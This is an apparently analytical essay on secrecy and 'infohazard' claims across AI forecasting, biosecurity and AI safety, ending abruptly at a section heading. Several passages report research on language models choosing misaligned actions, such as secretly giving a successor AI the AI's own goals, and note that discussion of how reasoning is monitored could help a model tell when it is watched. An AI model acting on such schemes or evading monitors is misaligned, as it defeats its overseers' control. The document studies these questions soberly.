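| They fitted a curve to scores on a set of AI research tasks, but the simulation used their own guesses instead | Said the curve had informed the guesses, and agreed to make this clear |
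| A widely shared graph did not come from the model | Agreed that it was unrepresentative |
| Run backwards, the model implied that AI progress had become 66 per cent faster since 2022, while one author's own estimate of AI's help was 3 to 30 per cent | Made this part of the model more elaborate, but kept the original equation |

The forecasters thanked the physicist and paid a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, called their forecast the best available, and challenged others to produce a better one. They first said that the critique would not change their overall estimate much, then edited their reply to say that it plausibly might. The physicist also made a correction, having wrongly accused them of leaving a parameter out of their write-up when it was in a table.

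Over the next year and a half, the AI 2027 team publicly changed its forecast several times. At the end of 2025 it moved the forecast later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". By spring 2026 the team had moved the forecast earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding at mid-2028, down from late 2029.

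In August 2026, the group accepted part of what the physicist had said. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagreed strongly about whether the curve should accelerate. They added methods based on how much AI was helping programmers and on AI companies' revenue. In November, after the METR report, they listed possible reasons their model had underestimated the speed-up.

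The physicist was right about many of the model's faults, and the 2027 date may still prove correct. Anyone can see both because the forecast and the reasoning behind it are public. A forecaster who kept their reasons secret could have changed their mind just as often, and for equally bad reasons, without anybody noticing.

Publishing a forecast's code doesn't reveal every reason its authors believe it. In a later discussion, one commenter doubted that the curve-fitting had much influence on the authors' views and compared it to a rough sanity check. A member of the team replied that this was somewhat accurate but undersold the model. The 2027 date had first come from his own median estimate, which rested on arguments about training methods and a crude early version of one of the models. The team then developed the story and the supplements at the same time. Refuting the model may therefore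 leave much of the authors' confidence intact.

### Strategy in private documents

*AI 2027* went out to many readers for criticism before publication. One person who followed the project saw comments from dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, on drafts that went through dozens of revisions in Google Docs. But a team member said that almost none of those readers looked at the write-up of the timelines model. The team asked a few forecasters to review that part, mainly to estimate its numbers, and none of them raised the physicist's objections. The faults came to light only after publication, when someone the team had not chosen read the code.

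Wei Dai, one of the few outsiders who had engaged with MIRI's research, asked on LessWrong why so much discussion of AI safety happened in private drafts. He had noticed that these drafts often attracted ten times as many comments as a typical post on the Alignment Forum, a public site for technical work. Some of the comments came from people who almost never wrote in public. Many of the arguments in the comments never reached the final version, so only people with access to the draft saw them.

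Eight replies gave reasons, and only one mentioned information hazards. It listed them in passing, along with protecting an organisation's reputation, and its author thought that for many documents literal secrecy mattered less than a general sense of safety. All eight said something about candour. People wanted to make mistakes in private, avoid going on the record with a passing thought, or escape the hostility of public threads. One commenter said that polishing a remark for the public took three to five times as long. Three also liked the software, especially being able to comment on a particular line.

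The group is small and self-selected, and people with a serious hazard in mind might not have described it on a public forum. Still, the answers suggest that strategy discussions often stay private for reasons that would apply even if their contents were harmless. Most of these are good reasons to keep an early draft private, but weaker reasons never to publish the objections it attracted.

One defender of circulating drafts privately argued that authors get better criticism by choosing their readers, and that work should become public once it is finished. He thought the biggest problem was that capable people might never get into the networks where drafts circulate. He hoped insiders would notice newcomers' good public comments and invite them in, but another participant doubted that people generally do this. A third said they felt anxious about commenting on private drafts because a foolish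 remark might mean no more invitations. That person had seen a couple of important drafts, still unpublished, only after learning of them by accident and asking for access.

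## Can critics assess a biological danger whose details are withheld?

Almost nobody disputes that some biological information is too dangerous to publish, but people disagree about how much a critic can judge without it. Several of the institutions in this debate are also involved in the disputes over AI. Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, also paid for research on engineered pandemics, and much of the argument took place on the Effective Altruism Forum.

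### A sceptic asks for the details

In 2023 David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes the blog Reflective Altruism, began a series arguing that the existential risk from biology may be lower than many effective altruists suppose. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Thorstad wrote that he had struggled with the series because nobody would tell him exactly what the risk was. When he asked senior effective altruists, including some who worked on biosecurity, they told him the details were an information hazard. They also declined his proposal that government experts, at a major health agency or even the CIA, assess the danger independently. One of them said they understood why he could not believe them without a detailed argument, and that they could live with that.

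Only Thorstad's side of these exchanges is public. He doesn't name the people he spoke to, and they may remember the conversations differently.

Withholding details from a blogger is easy to defend because he might publish them, but withholding them from a health agency needs a further reason. Those who declined may have feared that official interest would start a weapons programme somewhere, they may have already briefed officials they trusted, or they may have had no safe way to hand the material over. Thorstad's account is consistent with all of these reasons, and also with the possibility that they did not want anyone to check their argument.

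Another sceptic ran into this problem. *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* says that open discussion was hard because many effective altruists with biosecurity expertise strongly believed the topic was too dangerous to discuss in detail.

The risk estimates were public, and a commenter collected several of them in the replies to *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a 2023 forum post. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the existential risk from biology at 3 per cent over a century, while 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation for people who want to do good, put it at around 0.1 per cent. In a forecasting tournament, domain experts thought engineered pathogens 1.8 times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, thought them about one-seventh as likely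 as nuclear war to do so. The experts may have known something the superforecasters did not, but people who already fear pandemics are also more likely to make a career of studying them. An outsider can't tell how much of the gap each of these explains.

A critic can still examine part of the case without learning about any pathogen. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* divides the danger into direct routes, which kill everyone, and indirect routes, which might kill so many people that the survivors could never rebuild an industrial civilisation. The author tentatively thinks most of the existential risk comes from indirect routes. If so, much of the disagreement is about whether survivors could rebuild, which historians and economists can debate in public.

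### When the reasons for a policy are secret

The governance post was mainly about how secrecy affected people inside the field. Its author disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded the author's research, then criticised the funder for controlling almost all of the movement's community-building in biosecurity. The author wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff were unusually cautious about hazards and had too little time to explain their thinking one to one, so junior people adopted senior people's conclusions without learning the reasons. A researcher who read a draft complained of a "gospel" of approved projects and was tired of newcomers asking whether they would work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light.

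The post's main policy example was a stockpile of powered respirators, which use a fan to supply filtered air. Buying them for 1 per cent of the world's population, or 80 million people, at $500 each would cost $40 billion, not counting storage. They last about five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost around $8 billion a year. The author argued that advocates could not justify such spending without explaining how a new pathogen might cause irretrievable destruction and why ordinary equipment would not be enough.

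Advocates could at least publish how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the stockpile to be worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that the stockpile would save all 80 million users in a catastrophe and that a government will pay $1 million to save a life. The stockpile would then be worth $80 trillion in a catastrophe. At a cost of $8 billion a year, it would be worthwhile if the yearly chance of a catastrophe exceeded 1 in 10,000 ($8 billion ÷ $80 trillion). If it would save only a tenth of the users, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 1,000. A finance ministry could challenge every number in that calculation without the withheld details, which it would need only to find out why the advocates thought a catastrophe was so likely.

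One commenter doubted that advocates needed the withheld details at all, and advised them to use the least hazardous justification available. The commenter argued that natural pandemics justify most plans to respond to an outbreak, and that the risk of a laboratory accident justifies many plans to prevent one. When the author asked about respirators, the commenter thought accidents could probably justify developing very good equipment, and natural outbreaks could easily justify stockpiling basic equipment. The commenter added that policymakers rarely think in terms of expected value, though defence departments might respond more to deliberate threats.

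This is good advice when the public argument is strong enough by itself. It helps less with the $40 billion stockpile, because the commenter's argument from natural outbreaks applied only to basic equipment. Following the advice also makes criticism less useful. If an advocate secretly worries about an engineered pathogen, a critic who shows that natural pandemics do not warrant the expense has refuted an argument the advocate never relied on.

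Much of the biosecurity field's opacity had nothing to do with hazards. The head of biosecurity grantmaking at Effective Giving, which advises donors, said the other obstacles to sharing information there were the time it takes to write things up, relationships with prospective donors, and public relations. The grantmaker thought these were generally easier to overcome than the hazard problem and hoped to share more. An outsider who assumes that silence in biosecurity must be about pathogens will often be wrong, though this doesn't show that anyone at Effective Giving passed off an awkward fact as a hazard.

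Secrecy also influenced what people worked on. One commenter chose to work on ultraviolet light partly because it was hard to misuse, though they suspected a more sensitive technology might have done more good. Junior people on secret projects also struggle to prove their competence because they can't show employers their work.

The post's most serious charge was that secretive advocacy was already causing a backlash against effective altruists in biosecurity. The author took this claim from an unnamed mentor, who gave no example. The closest thing to an example was a sympathetic professor's confusion about how people expected to solve a problem they could not discuss.

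Thorstad's series quoted the post, and a reader who later saw the claim there asked what the backlash consisted of. Tessa Alexanian, co-author of the guidance for newcomers, offered several links but described them as examples of suspicion or criticism, not a backlash. One link led to Thorstad's own series, so the evidence was partly circular. Another led to a 2019 article in which Filippa Lentzos asked whether "splashy philanthropy" would make the field focus on the wrong risks. The reader understood Lentzos to be saying that the feared events were extremely unlikely in the near term. That is a disagreement about priorities, which revealing the secret details might not settle. Effective altruists in biosecurity clearly had critics, but nobody in the thread identified a policy that had failed because its advocates withheld their reasons.

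### Eleven anonymous experts

People who work in biosecurity also complain about its secrecy. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* contains responses from 11 experts, all at least mid-career, including government policymakers, grantmakers and researchers. Four mainly wanted more openness, two were the most cautious, and the other five fell in between. These counts depend on how one reads the answers, because most of the experts saw dangers in both openness and secrecy. At least five said the right amount of disclosure depends on the audience, and none proposed publishing instructions for a weapon.

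The most cautious expert would withhold threat models, specific examples and even some broad categories of information from the public unless disclosure was absolutely necessary to reach the intended audience, and noted that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. Someone with that view would have to refuse Thorstad nearly everything he asked for, whether or not the argument was sound.

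But insiders met similar refusals. When one expert entered the field, they found it surprisingly hard even to define the problem, because colleagues would not describe it. The expert thought secrecy led people to overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and made outsiders doubt whether the worries were justified.

Another expert described a case in which secrecy hampers the people who are supposed to prevent harm. Companies that sell synthetic DNA have to judge whether an order could be dangerous, but the government gives them only some of the sequences it believes could be dangerous. In this expert's view, the government was treating the companies as "untrusted third parties", and this was probably the best argument against secrecy about hazards.

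A third expert went further, saying that a small number of people had used concerns about hazards "to accumulate a great deal of power and influence in biosecurity". The expert liked most of them but said that, on subjects where their reasoning could be checked, they made too many mistakes to deserve so much trust. The expert suspected that their secret threat models contained severe errors too. The expert had also heard plenty of supposedly sensitive information and was generally unimpressed by it.

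This accusation is stronger evidence than a complaint from an outsider who has heard no secrets, and it comes from the field where hazards are hardest to deny. But it is an unsupported statement by one anonymous person about other anonymous people, and none of the other ten made the same accusation. The expert's method is still useful, because an outsider who can't examine someone's secret reasoning can look at how often that person is right about related questions anyone can check.

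Two other answers suggest innocent explanations for some of the silence. An expert in government said academics struggle to handle sensitive findings and may need a safe way to pass them on, which might explain why Thorstad's contacts did not go to an agency. Another said people often avoid accusing a country of having a biological weapons programme because they want to work with that country later.

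### Which claims about AI can outsiders test?

The person who could live with Thorstad's disbelief was being consistent, because someone who wants nothing from a sceptic doesn't have to persuade them. A group that wants a law has a much harder time defending that position, because the law would bind people who have not seen the secret evidence. The group therefore owes the public at least some claims that other people could test and find false.

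In AI, the obvious candidate for such a danger is a chatbot that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The public evidence for this used to be poor. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and found it at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in its methods and transparency. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google nevertheless strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help such a person.

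Alarming transcripts can't settle whether chatbots' answers about biological weapons help anyone cause harm, because people on both sides of that dispute would expect such transcripts to exist. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) recounts how, in April 2026, experts who test chatbots for AI companies described answers that had frightened them. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, asked for the pathogen's name to stay out of print, according to the Greek outlet LiFO's *Τα AI chatbots μπορούν να περιγράψουν πώς φτιάχνονται βιολογικά όπλα*. That was a sensible precaution, but it left readers unable to judge the advice. The companies replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

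Two studies from February 2026 measured how much AI helps novices with biology tasks by comparing novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) was a randomised trial in a laboratory, using harmless tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks done on a computer.

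| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Questions and coding, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Measure | Share who finished the core tasks | Accuracy |
| With AI | 5.2 per cent | Just over 17 per cent |
| Internet only | 6.6 per cent | About 5 per cent |

AI greatly improved novices' performance on computer-based tasks but made no clear difference in the laboratory. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI. The study describes this as 4.16 times greater accuracy, but that figure is an odds ratio. On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

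The laboratory trial makes a huge effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it does not rule out a moderate one. Only nine people finished the core tasks, and Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes would detect a doubling of the odds only 36 per cent of the time. Participants with AI tended to get further through the steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

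Before the trial's results were known, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the novices with AI would finish, compared with 12 per cent of the others. They overestimated the AI group's success about fivefold and expected a benefit that did not appear. These forecasters did not necessarily have secret threat models, but their error is a reason to be wary of expert judgement about biological danger when nobody can check it.

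Other researchers could then question the explanation for the result. Some people had blamed the novices' failures on a lack of hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, working with colleagues from the nonprofit SecureBio and the think-tank RAND, went through the participants' conversations and notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). The original coding implied that 56 people with AI had started one of the hardest tasks correctly and only 12 had completed it, a success rate of 21 per cent. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used an approach that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41 per cent. Wrong advice from the AI explained part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so the February result is a poor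 guide to what current models can do.

SecureBio has also argued openly against relying on would-be attackers' inexperience for protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (October 2026) wrote that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which is weaker support than a trial, but other biologists can now dispute the claim in public.

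The computer-based study also gives outsiders a reason to ask companies for their own figures to support their assurances about safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards. Some may have had trouble without mentioning it, so this does not prove that the safeguards failed nine times in ten.

A company can test a narrower claim before it releases a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices spent five hours planning a biological attack pathway with either Reflection's new model or Kimi K3, another company's model. Those with Reflection's model scored lower. This is some evidence that releasing Reflection's model would add little to the danger, but comparing two models can't show how much either helps novices beyond what they could do with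 the internet alone.

Both February studies had to manage the risks of publication, and both reported how much AI had helped without telling readers how to do anything dangerous. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publishing the laboratory trial and authorised publication, although two of the trial's funders had a representative on the board. Zhang and colleagues called their findings a potential attention hazard and published aggregated results without operational detail, arguing that concealment would impede the development of safeguards.

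These studies measured whether AI helps novices with biology, so they could not answer Thorstad's question of whether a particular secret pathogen could end civilisation or whether anyone would try to make it.

### The warning about mirror life

The danger of mirror bacteria did move from private discussion to public argument. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. Scientists had begun early work towards making one, partly because it might be medically useful. The worry is that one could spread through soil and dust and infect people, animals and plants with little defence against it.

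Accounts differ slightly on who first raised concerns about mirror life. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, writes that someone in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group suggested looking into the risk, and that in 2019 the organisation began funding the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity issues, including this one. The New York Times (2024) reported that Esvelt took his concerns to Open Philanthropy's experts. In both accounts, a funder and a researcher discussed the danger well before scientists published a warning in *Science* in December 2024. In a press release, *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024), the J. Craig Venter Institute said that the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and that the scientists wanted a broad conversation about the risks.

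They also published their reasons for going public, which *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* shared with Effective Altruism Forum readers. They expected technical progress to make mirror bacteria easier to create whether or not anyone mentioned the danger, so they wanted the discussion to start while creating them was still very difficult. One commenter thought a public example would help even people who were more worried about some other, secret danger, because it gave everyone something concrete to argue about. Another replied that the field already had examples, such as disputed experiments on making pathogens more dangerous.

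Anyone who asks Thorstad's question now can get at least one specific answer, mirror life, and other scientists can check it for mistakes. Nothing in his account shows that mirror life was among the details he could not get in 2023.

Mirror life was also unusually suitable for disclosure. Nobody could build a mirror bacterium soon, and the main remedy was for scientists to agree not to build one, which they could hardly do without hearing about the danger. Neither would be true of a pathogen that one skilled person could make next year. Open Philanthropy's part in the mirror life warning therefore shows that people in its circle could disclose a frightening threat model, but it doesn't show that the threat models they kept secret were sound.

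## Has the hazard label been used to stop criticism itself?

Thorstad's contacts withheld the details behind their own claims, but by his account they did not try to stop him from publishing his doubts. However, people on LessWrong have called a criticism itself dangerous at least twice, in 2010 and in 2020, which makes the harshest version of the complaint easier to support. Since 2025, AI safety researchers have also debated whether writing about AI that misbehaves could teach AI to misbehave. If it could, almost any warning would be a hazard.

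### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument about "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposed design for an AI that would act on an idealised version of what humanity wants. Roko reasoned that such an AI would wish people in the past had done more to reduce the risk of extinction. It could not change what they had done, but if some of them had foreseen that it would punish anyone who knew of the threat and did too little, fear might have made them do more. The AI might therefore have a reason to carry out the punishment. A threat can't influence somebody who has never thought of it, so reading the argument supposedly put people at risk.

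*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that Roko was arguing against building such an AI, although later accounts often describe his post as a way of frightening people into giving money to AI research. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob to the gates of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), Roko replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the institute to choose a design that could not threaten people who were trying to reduce the risk. His post therefore criticized Yudkowsky's plan on a forum that Yudkowsky had founded.

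Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. In his reply, which IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* quotes, he said people should not think in detail about superintelligences considering blackmail, because that was "THE ONLY POSSIBLE THING WHICH GIVES THEM A MOTIVE" to carry it out. He later wrote on Reddit that he had been shocked that somebody who thought they had found an idea that would get people tortured had promptly posted it on the public internet. He added that he had not meant that Roko was right, and that he regretted not making that clear.

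The later explanation is a reason to scold Roko, but a poor reason to keep a ban for years. If the argument was wrong, explaining why would have reassured anyone it had frightened.

*Infohazards vs Fork Hazards* offers a better defence. Some ideas are probably false but would be hazardous if true, so there is a reason not to spread them either way. When someone keeps quiet for this reason, onlookers wrongly assume that they believe the idea. One participant in the discussion had seen people make this mistake about the basilisk. This reasoning may well describe Yudkowsky's position, but it would be a bad rule for handling criticism. Under it, someone who thought a proposed AI would torture people could never say so, because the warning would be either false or hazardous. Yet if they were right, the designers would urgently need to hear it. Raising the point privately first would solve part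 of the problem.

Nobody has shown that the danger was real. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki page *Roko's basilisk*, this kind of blackmail would need a great deal of shared information and trust between the AI and its victim, which does not appear to exist. There is some evidence of distress. Roko wrote that the idea had given one person at the institute terrible nightmares. But that is a hazard to the reader, and a warning at the top of the post would have let readers decide for themselves whether to continue.

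The ban also helped spread the idea. Other websites began discussing it because it was forbidden, while LessWrong users, who had promptly rejected Roko's main points, had little opportunity to say so. In 2014 a writer in Slate described LessWrong users as "freaked out" by the basilisk. RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, called it an argument that people used to solicit donations, and other outlets repeated this without giving an example. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, the user waitingforgodel, angry about deletions on the site, threatened to lobby for a law that would make a dangerous AI more likely. The user was also building a website to republish deleted posts.

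The basilisk ban is the clearest case of someone using a hazard claim to remove a criticism, and Yudkowsky, who made the claim, had also proposed the plan Roko was criticising. The ban is weaker evidence that he wanted to avoid the criticism, because other users were already rejecting Roko's argument and he hardly needed a ban to win the debate. Genuine but badly handled caution explains his behaviour at least as well.

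### The dispute over the CDC

In early March 2020, two LessWrong users published *Credibility of the CDC on SARS-CoV-2*, which listed ways they thought the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had misled the public about the new coronavirus. As late as 29 February, the agency was reporting no community spread while testing very few people who had not been to China or near a confirmed case. It also advised healthy people not to wear masks. The authors guessed that the agency wanted to save masks for health workers, and conceded that this might have been the best way to allocate them. But they took the advice as a sign that the agency put "getting the outcome it wants" ahead of the literal truth.

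David Manheim, who had studied pandemic preparedness for his dissertation and for Open Philanthropy, called the post an infohazard. In *A Personal (Interim) COVID-19 Postmortem*, Manheim (2020) recounts saying that it "would very plausibly lead to many more people dying", that the authors should have consulted somebody able to vet it, and that the site's administrators should take it down. In the comments he compared publishing it to the unilateralist's curse. He added that requiring readers to log in would remove about 95 per cent of his concern, since the post would then be unlikely to go viral.

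One co-author replied that she would withdraw any claim that proved false, but was unsure whether bad consequences alone were reason enough. She asked how anyone could know the consequences if people discouraged such posts. She said trust in the agency might save lives by getting people to vaccinate and wash their hands, but she could not rely on the evidence for that if others were free to suppress evidence against it. Taylor later made much the same objection to MIRI's secrecy.

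Ben Pace, who helped run the site, refused to delete the post. In *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies*, Pace (2020) wrote that he knew of only two kinds of information that biosecurity specialists in the community agreed on suppressing: designs for pathogens that could kill millions, and weaknesses in systems that somebody could attack now. Criticism of a government agency fit neither category. He imagined a worst case in which the post went viral and people later died because they ignored a quarantine. He accepted that lives were at stake, but compared the case to GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose early criticism of charities might have cost them donations but helped donors find much better ones. He also thought the agency was most likely to improve during a crisis.

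Pace's rule was harder to define than he first thought. He said he would remove advice on how to escape a quarantine, then added a note doubting even this, because people who give such advice often do so out of distrust of the government. He also stretched the definition of an infohazard to include arguments with false conclusions. Bostrom's term covers only true information, so the hazard argument could apply only to the post's true claims. Manheim also thought that the post was full of mistakes, and if he was right about a particular claim, it was an error to correct rather than an infohazard.

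Manheim replied to Pace that his complaint was mainly about standards. He said that the post contained errors and that it told uninformed readers they would be better off not listening to the agency. But another commenter had taken him to mean that the post was true and that its authors should have kept quiet anyway. In the original thread, Manheim conceded that people probably overused the word "infohazard" when discussing reputations, and that he had done so himself. That June he called his hazard claim and his request for removal "stupid", and said he had apologised.

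He also thought he had been too close to the situation. He had discussed pandemic plans with senior people at the agency a few years earlier and had been overconfident about its response. Nothing suggests that he was protecting himself. He seems to have trusted an institution he knew and sincerely feared the effect of attacking it. A hazard claim can shield an institution from criticism in this way even if nobody intends it to.

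One of the post's authors later reviewed its claims. She judged that five described things that had already happened and still stood. She also found that the agency had been right about the low risk from packages, that the post had been right about masks, and that a dispute about people leaving quarantine was too vague to settle. She was assessing her own work, though she did count a point against herself, and she admitted that she had not foreseen how politicised public health would become. Nobody measured whether the post made readers less likely to follow good advice, so the harm Manheim feared has been neither shown nor ruled out.

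### Could warnings about AI make it worse?

A more recent argument could in principle apply to every critic who describes how AI might go wrong. Language models learn from text, some of which predicts that AI will deceive people or resist being switched off. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that a model trained on such predictions might learn to fulfil them. He called for experiments and, if they confirmed the effect, for quick action by AI companies.

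Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four small language models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out writing about AI with a list of terms that flagged about 9 per cent of the text. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, which showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well in them for the other.

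They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions in each. In one scenario, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor could make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

| Training text | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on textbooks |
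|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Writing about AI removed | 31 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Extra stories of AI misbehaving | 51 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9 per cent | 6 per cent |

The second row suggests that what people write about AI affects how models behave. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as hostile mentions of intelligent machines, including film villains such as HAL 9000, so the result can't show how much of the drop came from removing critics' arguments and how much from removing science fiction.

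The third row is less alarming than it looks. Tice and colleagues wrote about 7.4 million misbehaviour documents to match 2,671 article-based scenarios, an average of 2,780 for each. These documents raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points on those scenarios and not at all on the textbook scenarios. Withholding one critical essay could hardly make a measurable difference.

Before releasing a model, companies train it further to make it helpful and safe. After that stage, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But the harm persisted when they added such stories only near the end of initial training, so the timing of exposure, which developers rather than critics control, seems to matter.

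The experiment has other limits. The models chose between two written options, which is much easier than acting in the world. They were also far smaller than commercial models, and training cost too much to repeat each run and see how much the results varied by chance. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner said the effect was still "pretty hypothetical".

A commercial model has shown a hint of something similar. A commenter on Turner's post pointed out that Anthropic had reported an early version of Claude 4 sometimes repeating details from fictional scenarios in one of the company's safety papers, including an invented chicken producer called Jones Foods. Repeating a name is much less worrying than adopting a character's motives, but it shows that safety research can influence a model's behaviour.

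### What should change, the training or the writing?

Most of the remedies under discussion are for developers, who could filter out harmful text, label it so that a model learns to treat it differently, or add better examples. In the experiment, adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and it still helped after the later safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

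The good examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. To write such a story, someone has to work out what the harmful action would be, so the most effective remedy depends on the kind of thinking that critics do. One commenter on Turner's post wanted to use moderately advanced AI to help control more advanced AI. Filtering could make that difficult too, by leaving the helper with no knowledge of how AI can fail.

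Filtering may also miss a lot. Another commenter looked at research on which training passages most influenced a model when it said it would rather stay switched on. The top passage was a script about HAL 9000, but the next was about a dying man facing a snake, so a model could learn about self-preservation from almost any adventure story.

Tice and colleagues do raise a concern much more specific than a general fear of pessimism. Detailed discussion of how researchers monitor a model's written reasoning might help a model work out when somebody is watching, so they think developers may need to filter such material out. Addressing this concern doesn't require anyone to stop criticising AI companies.

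Turner did not ask critics to hold back. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, asked him to add a prominent statement that people should keep discussing how AI could go wrong. Turner at first refused, saying this was too much defensive writing and that public discussion would do harm if the effect was strong and developers did nothing about it. He then added a note saying he did not think AI pessimists should stop sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would make no difference among trillions of tokens. Kokotajlo thanked him and said he expected some people to use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against those who warn about AI.

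The closest anyone in that discussion came to asking for restraint was a commenter who wanted websites to stop AI companies from collecting posts about misalignment, which would still let people read the argument. Critics would have a real grievance if someone used Turner's hypothesis to tell them to stop writing, because developers can deal with the problem during training.

### Silence by contract

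AI companies have restricted criticism more effectively without mentioning hazards. In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

Soon afterwards Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that Anthropic had also offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to sign a secret agreement of this kind. He said he was confident of this because of private information he could not share. Like people who make hazard claims, he was asking readers to trust undisclosed evidence, but his accusation was specific and others could confirm or deny it. A former employee who had left in mid-2022 soon confirmed having signed such an agreement. Another, who had left in June 2023, said the company had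 never offered one.

Sam McCandlish replied for Anthropic that it had never tied these promises to shares staff had already earned. He said the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, had begun removing them in June, and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. He also said some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this a straightforward lie, and a former employee said their own agreement had explicitly forbidden them to discuss it. Anthropic then said it did not deny having used confidential agreements, and that everyone was now free to say they had signed one.

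One commenter, who had run a startup, said that both clauses were standard in severance agreements. Companies use them to avoid public disputes with former staff and to stop other employees from demanding the same terms. That explanation is plausible and innocent, but it concerns the company's money and reputation, not danger to the public. The agreements also hid more than a hazard claim does, because a person who says "that's an infohazard" at least reveals that they are withholding something, while someone bound by one of these agreements could not even explain their silence.

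### What can so few cases show?

Only the basilisk ban clearly removed a criticism on the grounds that it was hazardous. The man who tried to have the CDC post removed failed and later apologised. MIRI's internal secrecy and the refusals to explain biological risks made criticism harder, but in those cases people mostly withheld their own information. Taylor's account of colleagues discouraging a post about AI timelines is closer to suppressing criticism, but it relies on her memory, and the post concerned a forecast.

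One clear case in more than a decade shows that this can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it does. One known case implies about one hidden case if half of all such suppressions become public, but about 49 if only one in fifty does. A commenter discussing the basilisk suggested that censorship might work 99 per cent of the time and that people hear only about the failures. The commenter said that a technology forum on Reddit had automatically deleted every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Others doubted that active users would miss this kind of moderation for long.

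At least one of the Anthropic agreements stayed hidden for about two years in a community that constantly discusses itself, even though the person who signed it knew exactly what they had been asked to conceal. Hazard claims carry no such legal threat, and anyone who resents one can complain in public, as waitingforgodel did. But an author who drops a criticism after a convincing private warning has no reason to complain, so such cases would be the hardest to find.

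## What evidence would tell genuine caution from protective secrecy?

When somebody refuses to explain a claim, the refusal may be the only evidence an outsider has about whether the explanation is any good. Economists have worked out what a listener can infer from silence, mostly by studying companies that choose what to tell investors. Their models help a listener judge how strong a hidden argument is likely to be, but the listener has to look at what else the person does to judge why they are hiding it.

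### When silence is bad news

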